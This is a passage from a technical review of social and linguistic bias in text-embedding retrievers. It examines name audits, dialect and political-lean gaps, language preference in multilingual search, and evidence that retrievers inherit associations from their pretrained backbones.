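| 0.01 | 17.4% | 2.6% | 87 and 13 |

A stricter cutoff makes the imbalance worse. If the employer looks at only ten people and the standard deviation is 0.02, about eight of them come from the favoured group.

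The spreads are invented, but they are plausible for models where the average gap between matching and non-matching occupations, such as accountants and designers, is only 0.0437. Most applicants for an accounting job are accountants, so substantive differences between them probably separate their scores by less than that, and a shift of 0.01 matters more.

Selecting only the highest-scoring résumés can also reveal a difference that is hard to see in the averages. Average cosine similarities for White and Black men's names differed significantly in only four of the nine occupations, but résumés with White men's names were selected more often in all 27 selection tests.

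### How strong the evidence is

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalysed the data to measure the size of the gaps. For White and Black men's names with GritLM, they took the top 50 places in each search and divided the lower selection rate by the higher one. The ratio averaged 0.763, or about 28 places against 22. The lowest was 0.042, or 48 places against two. The ratio was below 0.8, a traditional threshold for discrimination in US employment, in 55.4% of searches, and below two thirds in 20.7%.

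These figures overstate the bias, because chance also produces unequal numbers and the ratio always divides the lower rate by the higher one. If coin flips decided who got each of the 50 places, the average ratio would be 0.81, and 48% of searches would fall below 0.8. The comparison is imperfect because the same résumé competes under many names. Still, the typical imbalance in a single search seems modest, and the main evidence for bias is that the same group loses repeatedly.

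The chi-square tests do show that, but they are extremely sensitive. The 99 accounting descriptions produce 105,336 selections. If each test pools all the selections for an occupation, as the paper's description suggests, even a White share of 50.5% would give a χ² of 10.5 and count as a significant preference.

Pooling also treats related observations as independent. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) tested six embedding models for hiring and first pooled up to 290 million similarities between men's and women's biographies. A difference of only 0.0046 had a p-value of practically zero. But each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so Yadav switched to a test that treats each of 28 professions as a single observation.

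In a name audit, the unit of analysis should be the name. Suppose the effects of individual names on a score have a standard deviation of 0.01, for reasons unrelated to race. The averages of two random sets of 20 names would then typically differ by about 0.003 (0.01 × √(2/20)), which the chi-square test could easily detect. Because the same names appear in every occupation and the three models are related, the same chance difference could recur across all 27 tests. A permutation test over names, like the one in WEAT, would show how often a random division of the names produces an equally large gap. Wilson and Caliskan did not run one, so 27 wins out of 27 are weaker evidence than they appear.

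### When the names are equally common

The supplementary test bears most directly on whether the bias is inherited. In the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in text as the Black men's names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations in the United States. These tests compared names like John, Kevin and Sarah with names like Jamal, Tyrone and Keisha. In the supplementary test, they kept the Black names, résumés and models the same but used White names about as frequent as the Black men's names, such as Spencer, Randall and Melinda.

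The result reversed. Black names were now ahead in 51.9% of the 27 tests and White names in 22.2%.

This suggests that the models respond to how common a name is, which would point to the pretraining corpus as the source. "John" appears there far more often than "Jamal", so the backbone has more chances to learn which words usually surround it. Contrastive training uses much less text, but names that are common in the pretraining corpus are probably common in contrastive pairs too, since many of those pairs also come from the web. Matching names for frequency therefore can't show which stage is responsible.

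The frequencies are also estimates, since Wilson and Caliskan counted names in DOLMA, a public corpus of about three trillion tokens, rather than in Mistral's private corpus. John is surely more common than Jamal in both, but the counts are less reliable for other names because they include every use of the word. "May" occurs 281 million times, more often than "John", presumably because it is also a month. The counts for Kenya, Virginia and Jackson have similar problems.

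### Familiarity, group associations and spelling

The reversal may be due to differences in how common the names are. A model may have a less settled representation of a rare name, or the name may take up more of the résumé's vector and leave less for the qualifications. If this were the whole explanation, more common names would do better regardless of group. The table allows a check by giving the median number of occurrences in DOLMA for each of the paper's sets of 20 names.

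| Set of names | Main tests | Supplementary test |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10.1 million | 1.8 million |
| White women | 10.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Black men | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Black women | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |

Differences in how common the names are may contribute to the results, but they can't explain them alone. Black women's names are about a quarter as common as Black men's, but they were ahead in 66.7% of tests and behind in 14.8%. In the main tests, White names were about 20 times as common as Black names among women and 5.5 times as common among men, yet the White advantage was total among men and much smaller among women. White women's names were also more common than Black women's in the supplementary test.

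Another explanation is that the models associate groups of names with qualities that matter for jobs, as they associate "nurse" with women. This fits the poor results for Black men's names, which also match what field studies of employers have found. It could also explain the reversal, because the replacement names differ from the originals in more than frequency. Some of them, such as Timmy, Scotty, Ethel and Mildred, suggest a child or somebody long retired, and White names may have lost ground because of these associations with age or informality.

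Neither explanation implies that a White name adds a fixed bonus. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, the name made up much more of the text, so a fixed bonus should have been easier to see, but White names were ahead in only 62.9% of tests and Black names in 33.3%.

A third possibility is tokenization. Software often splits a rare name into several tokens, and the number of tokens might affect the vector. Wilson and Caliskan did not test this, but evidence from other models is mostly against it. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found that the number of tokens made little difference to which names small generative models chose to complete a sentence.

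Black names were ahead only in tests with E5-mistral. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is the same model with more contrastive training, so the extra training must have removed those preferences. Any difference between E5-mistral and GritLM must also have arisen after pretraining, because both are built on Mistral-7B. Preferences shared by all three models could come from Mistral-7B, but Wilson and Caliskan did not test Mistral-7B itself.

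### Invented names in ColBERTv2

Any change to a text will change its vector somewhat, so an audit needs to compare name changes with other edits. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, did this for ColBERTv2, a late-interaction model with one vector per token. For each token in the query, the model finds the most similar token in the document, and the score is the sum of these similarities:

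S(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (**q**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ)

The queries were questions such as "Who is an experienced doctor?", and the documents were one-sentence profiles, such as "Neha has more than ten years of experience." Kong combined 33 professions, 14 profile templates and 120 pairs of names into 55,440 name swaps. A swap changed the score by 9.7% on average.

Much of the change in score from swapping names had little to do with gender or race. Swaps between a man's and a woman's name changed the score 1.21 times as much as swaps within a gender. Swaps between races changed it 1.09 times as much as swaps within a race, but the effect of race was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The number of tokens in a name had no significant effect either, although the tokenizer split 16 of the 18 Black names and 8 of the 18 White ones.

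A separate, smaller experiment compared names with other edits.

| Edit | Example | Average change in score | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name for another | Emily, Lakisha | 11.4% | 280 |
| An invented word for a name | Emily, Zephyrox | 13.7% | 280 |
| One institution for another | Harvard, Stanford | 4.7% | 120 |
| One adjective for another | dedicated, committed | 3.4% | 48 |
| One number for another | ten, fifteen | 1.5% | 280 |

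Replacing the name with "Zephyrox", an invented word tied to no ethnic group, changed the score slightly more than switching between a White and a Black name did. A model may be reacting to an unfamiliar word in place of a name, so a large change in score is not evidence that it is reacting to race or gender. The control is imperfect because an invented word also leaves the profile without a recognizable person, and Kong used only five swaps for each type of edit.

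These percentages ignore direction, so a model could react as strongly to Zephyrox as to Lakisha and still give Black names lower scores on average. Kong therefore examined how each of the 60 names shifted the contributions of query words such as "who" and "is". Race and gender together accounted for 35% of the variation between names, compared with 12% when Kong assigned the groups at random. For names left out of the calculation, race and gender predicted only 11% of the variation, and the letters in the names predicted about as much (13%). Because spelling differs between groups, these results don't show whether the model responds to spelling or to race and gender.

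A name's effect also depends on the rest of the text. In a simulation, Kong gave all 50 candidates in a pool the same name, then replaced it with another shared name. No candidate had a better name than the rest, but the top candidate changed in 45.5% of trials.

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to résumés, because a name makes up far more of a single sentence than of a thousand-word résumé. They also depend on technical details. An early version of Kong's code left out one of ColBERTv2's matrix multiplications, and the average change was 3.0% instead of 9.7%. Names also affect models that use one vector for a whole text. On a smaller set of 1,155 swaps, the score changed by 10.0% in DPR and 5.4% in Contriever, two older dense retrievers.

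Kong's results weaken the claim that Wilson and Caliskan's models respond to race itself, but they don't refute it. Wilson and Caliskan measured which group's names the models favored, and the models consistently disfavored Black men's names. But the result reversed with other White names, so it depends on which names represent a group, and neither study rules out that the models respond to something that only correlates with race. The distinction may not matter to an applicant, because a model that scores rare names lower disadvantages Black applicants if they have rare names more often than White applicants do, even if the model has learned no association with race.

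### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable name audit of the leading embedding models of 2025 and 2026, such as Qwen3 Embedding or EmbeddingGemma 2. Yadav's 2026 study is the closest, but it covers older multilingual models and measures how similar the embeddings of men's and women's biographies are within each profession, rather than changing names. It assumes that a less biased model places these biographies closer together.

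The average similarity was 0.776 for the base model, multilingual-e5-base. Fine-tuning the model as a classifier made no significant difference (0.764), but distillation reduced the similarity to 0.599. The teacher was the base model, so the student can't have inherited a stronger bias from it. The drop may not reflect gender at all, because the measure also falls if training spreads all the vectors out. When Yadav removed the component that all the vectors share, the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A second test, which measured preference for stereotyped sentences, found some stereotyping in the distilled models, but only in some categories.

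There are more name audits of generative models, and their results conflict. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that leading models disadvantage Black men. But Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In their own audit, of pain treatment, they made 1,386 comparisons between patients across 24 model configurations, and none remained significant after correction. Several audits found a preference for women, including *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, which found it in every model across 70 professions.

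## Audits of dialect, political lean and language

Researchers can test the effect of a name by replacing one word. Dialect, political lean and language affect the wording of a whole text, so researchers instead compare queries that ask about the same thing in different words, or documents with the same content in different languages. They usually measure which documents the search returns.

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested five dense retrievers for sensitivity to political lean and dialect: BGE-large, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, Octen-Embedding-8B and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. For comparison, they included BM25, a formula that uses no neural network. It scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words.

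### Political lean

For the political test, the researchers searched about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, a website that groups articles about the same story and labels their lean. They kept only groups with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. A language model then wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning version on the same aspect of the same story. One pair is about the economics of a higher minimum wage. The left-leaning query is about the benefits for low-income workers, and the right-leaning one is about the harm to employment and small businesses.

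The lean of a list of k results is

lean = (R − L) / k

where R and L are the numbers of right- and left-leaning articles in it. It runs from −1 to 1. The gap for a pair is the lean for the right-leaning query minus the lean for the left-leaning one, so it runs from −2 to 2 and is zero if the wording makes no difference.

The researchers also used 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals questions and one for asking conservatives. Two language models inferred each poster's politics from the body of the post, and the search used only the post's title. Many results were off topic, so the main analysis calculated political lean only from articles that two language models both judged relevant.

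Every method, including BM25, returned more articles from the asker's own side. In the paired test, the average gaps in lean ranged from 0.023 to 0.045 for the top ten results. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean of a ten-article list by 0.2, so the largest gap equals one replacement in every four or five pairs of searches, and the smallest equals one in about nine. A reader would probably not notice this in a single search, but it could add up over years of reading.

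The Reddit gaps look much larger, at 0.069 to 0.195, but the lists of relevant articles were short, so each article had a larger effect on the gap. Over all ten results, the dense retrievers' gaps were 0.020 to 0.056, close to those in the paired test.

### African American Language in health questions

The other test used 112,165 doctors' answers from HealthCareMagic, a website where patients ask medical questions. Given a patient's question, a search should find the doctor's answer to it. The researchers took 4,999 questions in what they call White Mainstream English and used software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They also compared 647 real questions that a classifier labelled as African American Language with 659 real questions in mainstream English.

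The measure is the reciprocal rank, 1/r, where r is the rank of the right answer. Its average over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. If three searches put the right answer at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53.

The table gives the gaps from both tests. A positive number means a tilt towards the asker's own side or a worse result for African American Language.

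| Search method | Lean, paired queries | Lean, Reddit (relevant articles only) | MRR loss, paired questions | MRR loss, real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 | 0.050 | 0.034 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.186 | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
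| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

A loss of 0.05 in MRR could mean that the right answer falls from first to second place for one question in ten, which would hardly matter to a patient who reads the first few results. It could also mean that the answer falls from first to hundredth place for one question in twenty, and those patients would never see it.

The paired figures probably overstate the gap, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because the software introduced errors as well as dialect. One rewrite begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored". "Might can" is a real feature of African American Language, but other rewrites changed "I" to "she" or garbled "might" into "mat". A control with as many errors but no dialect features, similar to the invented names in Kong's audit, would show how much the errors inflate the gap, but the study doesn't include one.

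The real questions don't have this problem, but they come from different patients with different complaints. Among the words that best distinguished the two groups were "she", "periods" and "baby", which reflect topic rather than dialect. Some of the gap may exist because one group's questions are harder to match with an answer.

To try to close the gaps, the researchers had a language model translate the 647 real questions into mainstream English before the search, and the results help to separate the two explanations. MRR rose by 0.032 for BGE-large, 0.044 for the Nemotron model and 0.023 for BM25. It changed by at most 0.005 for the other three models, although their gaps had been between 0.062 and 0.077.

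Tang and colleagues conclude that translation is not an adequate fix. But a good translation should have reduced the gap in those three models if dialect had caused most of it. Either the translations lost enough medical detail to cancel out the benefit, or most of the gap came from what the patients asked about. So for these models, the evidence that dialect itself does harm comes mainly from the synthetic rewrites.

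Even perfect retrieval would not remove the disadvantage that speakers of some dialects face. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, found that requests in several varieties of English led to worse results on all three of its benchmarks, and that the disadvantage persisted when the agent had retrieved the right evidence.

### Controlling for vocabulary

The gaps could arise simply because the two versions of a query contain different words. To test this, Tang and colleagues gave each word a score for how strongly it distinguishes one group's queries from the other's, and added up the scores in each query. For the paired sets they then fitted the equation

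gap = α + β × (difference between the two queries' vocabulary scores) + error

Here α is the gap expected when both queries have the same vocabulary score. If vocabulary explained the whole gap, α would be zero. For the dense retrievers, α was 0.018 to 0.031 in the political test and 0.021 to 0.047 in the health test, nearly as large as the original gaps. The researchers conclude that surface vocabulary does not fully explain the gaps.

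The results for BM25 cast doubt on this conclusion. BM25 depends only on words, so a control that removed the influence of vocabulary would have removed its whole gap. But 0.038 of its 0.043 gap remained in the political test, and all of its 0.024 gap remained in the health test. This is probably because the control reduces each query to a single total, and two queries with the same total can contain different words, which match different articles.

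The health estimate is also an extrapolation, because a pair with equal vocabulary scores would be unusual. The scores in a pair differed by 574 on average, with a standard deviation of 370.

On the Reddit questions, the same kind of control made the gaps of BGE-large and Qwen3-Embedding-8B statistically insignificant, but more than half of the gap remained for each of the other three dense retrievers. Vocabulary therefore explains at least part of the effect in real questions.

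Tang and colleagues also used the paired queries to train probes on each layer of the four open models. These simple classifiers predicted a query's political lean (left or right) or its dialect from its averaged hidden states. Their F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of cases found, was about 85% for political lean and 99% for dialect, compared with about 50% for guessing. At most layers, the hidden states also held information about lean or dialect that the models' initial token vectors did not, although BGE-large was an exception for politics.

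The 99% may be partly due to the garbled words in the rewrites, which are easy to detect. As with gender, information in a vector does not by itself bias a ranking.

### What BM25 implies about inheritance

BM25 has no backbone and no training pairs, so its gaps come from the wording of the queries and documents. Right-leaning articles contain more of the words that right-leaning readers use, and a doctor's answer is unlikely to contain "docta". A dense retriever that is sensitive to wording could have a similar gap even if both stages of its training were unbiased.

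Inheritance therefore can't explain the whole effect, but the comparison doesn't measure how much it does explain. In the paired political test, only OpenAI's model had a larger gap than BM25. In the health test, three of the dense retrievers lost about twice as much as BM25, and the other two lost about the same as BM25. Subtracting BM25's gap from theirs wouldn't isolate the effect of training, because a method that rarely ranks the right answer first has less reciprocal rank to lose.

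Work on German dialects also suggests that neural models share some weaknesses of word matching. *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (2024) used standard German queries to search for documents in dialects such as Bavarian. Word matching and neural models both did worse when the relevant documents contained dialect spellings. The paper attributes the neural models' difficulty to a lack of training in matching those spellings. If that is right, adding training pairs with dialect spellings could help even if the backbone had seen little dialect.

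### Relevance or bias

Some of the political gap may not be bias, because the two queries in a pair can be requests for different information. In the minimum-wage example, an article about job losses answers the right-leaning query better. If right-leaning outlets write more about job losses, even a perfect search engine would have a gap. To isolate bias, an audit would need pairs of queries that differ only in partisan wording, such as "How many illegal aliens did the government deport last year?" and the same question with "undocumented immigrants".

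Tang and colleagues accept that adapting results to the user can be legitimate. Sickle cell disease, for example, is more common in some groups than in others, so a patient's background can affect which medical documents are useful. They object to results that confirm people's opinions or give some people worse answers.

These two harms call for different responses. A search engine could give every user relevant results and still leave each political side reading its own outlets. Changing that would mean showing people articles that match their queries less well, which is a decision about the purpose of search rather than a correction of the similarity score. The dialect case is simpler because two patients with the same question need the same answer. Ranking that answer lower for one of them is a bias, whether it comes from unfamiliar spelling or from an association with a group of speakers.

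### Position and language in long documents

Language can also affect how much of a document its vector represents. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document. They arranged each set of articles in every possible order, so that no article's content could explain the results. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the whole document's vector and the vector of each article embedded separately. The table gives the results for four-article documents with mGTE, a multilingual model from Alibaba.

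| Languages in the document | First article | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Italian articles | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Four English articles | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| One Italian article, then three English | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In the Italian document, the first article dominates the embedding, so a search for the second article's content could easily miss the document. The drop is much smaller in English. In the mixed document, the advantage of the English articles makes up for their later position. German articles in later positions did not have this advantage, so the English result isn't simply due to most of the document being in one language. Chinese articles had a similar advantage in mGTE. A second model, jina-embeddings-v3, also represented later English articles better than later German ones.

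The position effect seems to come at least partly from the model's attention, which is heaviest at the start of the text. When Schuhmacher and colleagues made mGTE spread its attention evenly, the embedding reflected later English articles more strongly than a first article in another language, so the emphasis on the start had been hiding part of the language effect.

English articles were also the longest, which may have given them more weight. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese articles were on average 31% shorter than the English ones. The researchers compared vectors but didn't run searches, so the effect on rankings is unknown.

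### English or the language of the query

When a collection contains several languages, a preference for documents in the query's own language or for documents in English can distort the ranking. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured the first preference with a collection that contains every passage in 14 languages. Each query has 14 equally good passages, 13 of them in other languages. The table gives the percentage of those 13 that appeared in the top 20 results.

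| Model | English queries | Chinese queries | Vietnamese queries | Hindi queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 79.8 | 19.5 | 55.1 | 48.2 |
| bge-m3 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 76.4 |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 66.7 | 57.2 | 42.1 | 61.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 89.3 | 86.7 | 62.9 | 46.6 |

Models differ widely. With Chinese queries, multilingual-e5-large missed four fifths of the correct passages in other languages, while bge-m3 missed fewer than one fifth.

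In *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a preference for English. They searched collections with two correct documents per query, one in English and one in another language, and recorded the rank of the lower-ranked one. With Chinese queries, this rank averaged 651 for multilingual-e5-base and 15 for bge-m3. Hong and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to unrelated English documents that outrank the correct one. But the measure doesn't show which of the two correct documents ranked lower. It may well have been the English one, since the larger E5 model missed most passages in other languages when the query was in Chinese.

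*Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (Park and Lee, 2025) offers clearer evidence of a preference for English. Park and Lee translated retrieved documents into a given language and measured how far the translations rose in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 100. With bge-m3, translation into English scored 46.6 for Portuguese questions, while translation into Portuguese scored 39.2. English also scored higher than Korean for Korean questions (43.5 against 41.2), and was almost equal to Chinese for Chinese questions. However, the questions came from a dataset based mainly on English Wikipedia, which may have favoured English.

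Rerankers may add to both preferences. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that multilingual rerankers favoured documents in English and in the query's language.

### Does the preference follow the pretraining corpus?

Park and Lee grouped languages by their share of the pretraining corpora of recent language models. Translation into languages with a large share, such as English, raised documents the most, followed by languages with a medium share, such as Spanish, and a small one, such as Korean. They attribute this trend to pretraining but did not compare its effect with that of contrastive training. The results from Jang and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Multilingual-e5-large and bge-m3 both started from XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on web text in 100 languages, yet they differ greatly with Chinese queries. That difference arose after the original pretraining, though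 possibly in the further pretraining that bge-m3 had before its contrastive stage. Multilingual-e5-large also did worse with Chinese queries than with Hindi ones, even though the web contains far more Chinese.

Contrastive training could easily produce a preference for the query's language. Suppose the training data cover ten equally common languages and 95% of queries have a positive in the same language. A document in the query's language is then 9.5 times as likely to be the positive as its overall frequency implies (0.95/0.1), and one in another language only 0.056 times as likely (0.05/0.9). By the PMI formula, the ideal model at a temperature of 0.02 adds 0.02 × log(9.5/0.056), or about 0.10, to the cosine of every document in the query's language, relative to documents in other languages. This would be an acquired bias, and training on more pairs of the same kind would not remove it.

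Training on pairs of texts in different languages might remove language bias. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*, used contrastive training on XLM-RoBERTa and a multilingual embedding model from Nomic. The training data included translated sentences and queries paired with documents in another language. They report that this training reduced language bias.

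The most direct comparison of the two stages is *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), which measured how accurately models match meaning across more than 275 languages. Each test pairs an English sentence with a version whose meaning has been changed slightly, for instance by adding "not". A model passes if it places a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Accuracy in a language correlated strongly with the amount of text in that language in CC-100, the corpus used to train XLM-RoBERTa (0.77 and 0.73 on two datasets, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

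Alibaba has published how much data in each language it used for mGTE's pretraining and contrastive training. On three datasets, the model's accuracy in a language correlated at 0.62 to 0.68 with the amount of contrastive data and at 0.34 to 0.55 with the amount of pretraining data. The two amounts are probably correlated, since common languages supply more of both, so these figures can't establish a cause. Lower accuracy in Hindi also wouldn't necessarily mean that the model ranks Hindi documents too low.

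Still, the training pairs matter a great deal. LaBSE, a 471-million-parameter model that Google trained on translations, averaged 0.879, ahead of the 0.801 of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is about 17 times as large. Even LaBSE was not entirely neutral between languages. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) compared LaBSE's similarity scores for queries and the documents that a chatbot cited in reply. Documents in the same language as the query scored higher when that language was not English, but there was no significant difference for English queries.

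## Evidence from inside the models

Audits measure how much a score changes when a name, a dialect or a language is changed. They do not show which information in the vectors causes the change, or whether the backbone already had that information before contrastive training. Probes for dialect or political lean help only a little, because a vector can contain information that does not affect the score. Experiments that compare the finished model with its backbone, or that change something inside the model and measure the effect on the score, are more informative.

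### Reading a vector as words

When developers turn a language model into an embedding model, they remove its prediction head, the last layer, which computes token probabilities. But an embedding still consists of pooled hidden states, so researchers can reattach the head and read the embedding as a list of probable words.

*What Are You Token About?* (Ram, Bezalel and colleagues, 2022) applies BERT's word-prediction head to embeddings from DPR, a dense retriever built on BERT. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", the most probable words included "justices" and the correct answer, "nine". Contrastive training doesn't use this head, so the output was not guaranteed to make sense.

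Ram and colleagues also compared DPR with BERT as it was before contrastive training. Of the words that a question shares with the right passage, 63% were among the 20 most probable words for DPR's question vectors and 53% for its passage vectors. For BERT, the figures were 16% and 8%. Contrastive training made the words that matter for search much more prominent, but BERT's head could still turn the vectors into word probabilities. The answer "nine" may come from pretraining or, as Ram and colleagues point out, from similar questions in the contrastive training data.

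Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, got similar results with eight embedding models made from generative models (their "backbones") of up to 7 billion parameters. For a text about a video game, the backbones mostly produced words like "and" and "the", while the embedding models produced words like "game" and "November". The embedding models differed most from their backbones in the first principal component, the strongest single direction in the backbone's vectors. This component shrank in most of the models.

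That fits the idea that contrastive training removes a large shared component and leaves much of the rest unchanged. However, Nie and colleagues averaged the change over all texts. If training moved texts about nurses one way and texts about engineers the opposite way, the changes would cancel out, so the result doesn't show that any particular association survived.

### Search by an expected answer

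If a question's vector contains a likely answer, passages that mention that answer should score higher, whether or not they answer the question. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) call this search-by-answer bias. Their paper, *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, reports the closest test so far of whether pretrained knowledge affects similarity scores.

One of their queries is "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?" The dataset's answer is India, and the researchers drew an alternative, Bulgaria, from the answers to other citizenship questions. They then ran two tests, comparing the scores of two passages in each.

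| Test | Passage with the usual answer | Passage with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer differs | Mukul Roy has citizenship in India. | Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria. |
| Answer and relation conflict | Mukul Roy died in India. | Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria. |

In the second test, the passage with the usual answer is about the wrong thing. A retriever that matched only the person and the relation in the question would always rank it lower.

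To measure how strongly a model favours India, the researchers reattached the backbone's prediction head, gave the model the unfinished sentence "Mukul Roy is a citizen of", and computed

x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

If the head gave India a probability of 0.4 and Bulgaria 0.002, x would be log 200, or 5.3. Calculating x involves no passages. The researchers then calculated how well x correlates with the difference between the two passages' similarity scores, using 1,000 examples for each of eight retrievers.

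| Retriever | Correlation, only the answer differs | Usual answer ranked higher | Correlation, answer and relation conflict | Wrong relation ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
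| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

All the correlations are positive, but x accounts for only 4% to 27% of the variation in the first test and 2% to 9% in the second (the squared correlations).

The percentages in the last column depend heavily on which wrong relation the researchers chose. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the wrong passage never won when the question was about diplomatic relations and the passage was about a shared border. It won 99% of the time when the question asked for a product's manufacturer and the passage said, for example, who owned it, which is nearly the same thing. The correlations are more consistent. Avigad and colleagues also calculated them separately for each relation and model with at least 30 examples, and 84 of 91 were positive in the first test and 75 of 91 in the second.

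Ranking a true statement above a false one is hardly a fault, so the first test alone doesn't establish a harmful bias. The researchers also used QAMPARI, a set of questions with several correct answers each, and searched real passages instead of invented sentences. For each question, they compared a correct answer that the head ranked among its five most probable tokens with correct answers that it ranked below 20th. Every retriever they tested ranked evidence for the more probable answer higher. Well-known answers may simply appear in more passages, which would give them more chances to rank high. Even so, someone searching for treatments for a disease may mostly find the one that was already famous when the backbone was trained.

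### Does the expected answer come from pretraining?

In the main experiment, the head reads vectors from the retrieval-trained model, so x reflects both stages of training. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement on the original backbones and compared the new x with the finished retrievers' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.60 in the first test and from 0.19 to 0.31 in the second. They barely changed for most models, but in the first test E5-large's correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.60 and Contriever's fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

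A measurement made before contrastive training thus predicts how the finished model ranks passages. This is good evidence for inheritance but not proof, because the contrastive pairs may teach the same facts as the pretraining corpus. The model could have lost the link between Mukul Roy and India during contrastive training and then relearned it from those pairs.

Another weakness is that the researchers kept only examples where x was above zero, which was 59% to 84% of the candidates, depending on the model. The model therefore favoured the dataset's answer in every example, so the percentages in the table don't apply to factual questions in general. The discarded examples might have been more revealing. If a model wrongly favours Bulgaria and the retriever then ranks the Bulgarian passage first, the model's preference is a more likely cause than anything to do with the correct answer.

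It is also unclear whether x measures knowledge of a fact. A model trained without any text about Mukul Roy would probably favour India too, because the name is Indian. This uncertainty matters less for social bias, because stereotypes are also associations, like the one between an Indian name and India. A backbone that predicts "he" after "The engineer said that" could shift an engineering query towards male words in the same way, but Avigad and colleagues did not test this.

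Reichman and Heck (2024), in *Dense Passage Retrieval*, went beyond correlation by changing the facts stored in the backbone. They took 284 questions that DPR could answer and used three editing methods to overwrite the relevant facts in BERT with false ones. Then they gave the edited BERT the usual DPR training. Of the facts that the editing had successfully removed, 81% to 100% were still missing after training, depending on the method. They conclude that a retriever can only find information about facts stored in its backbone.

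But they could not directly check whether a fact was missing. They counted it as removed if a probe on the model's hidden states could no longer pick the right passage from a few candidates. An edit that damaged the hidden states more generally would also have made the probe fail.

### Rare names and places

If retrievers depend on their backbones' knowledge, they should do poorly on questions about people and places that the backbone rarely encountered. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) tested this with EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" DPR found a passage with the answer among its top 20 results for 49.7% of the questions, compared with 72.0% for BM25. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were 25.4% and 75.3%. DPR did well on entities with many links in Wikipedia but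 worse on those with fewer, while the number of links affected BM25 less.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because DPR also did better on entities that appeared in its contrastive training questions. Sciavolino and colleagues found stronger evidence by training DPR further on up to 8,000 facts about birthplaces, which raised its accuracy on that type of question from 25.4% to 73.9%. The training and test facts had no tokens in common, so the model had not learned anything about the people in the test, but had apparently learned to keep names distinct. The vectors of passages about birthplaces were close together before this training and more spread out afterwards. Updating only the part of DPR that embeds passages worked almost as well (72.8%), while updating only the part that embeds questions raised accuracy to 45.4%.

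The reattached head points to the same cause. When Ram and colleagues used it to read DPR's vector for a passage about Michael Jack as words, "michael" ranked low even though it was in the passage's title, a failure they call token amnesia. Adding vectors for the text's own words to the embeddings, with more weight on rare words, raised DPR's accuracy on EntityQuestions from 49.7% to 65.4% without new training.

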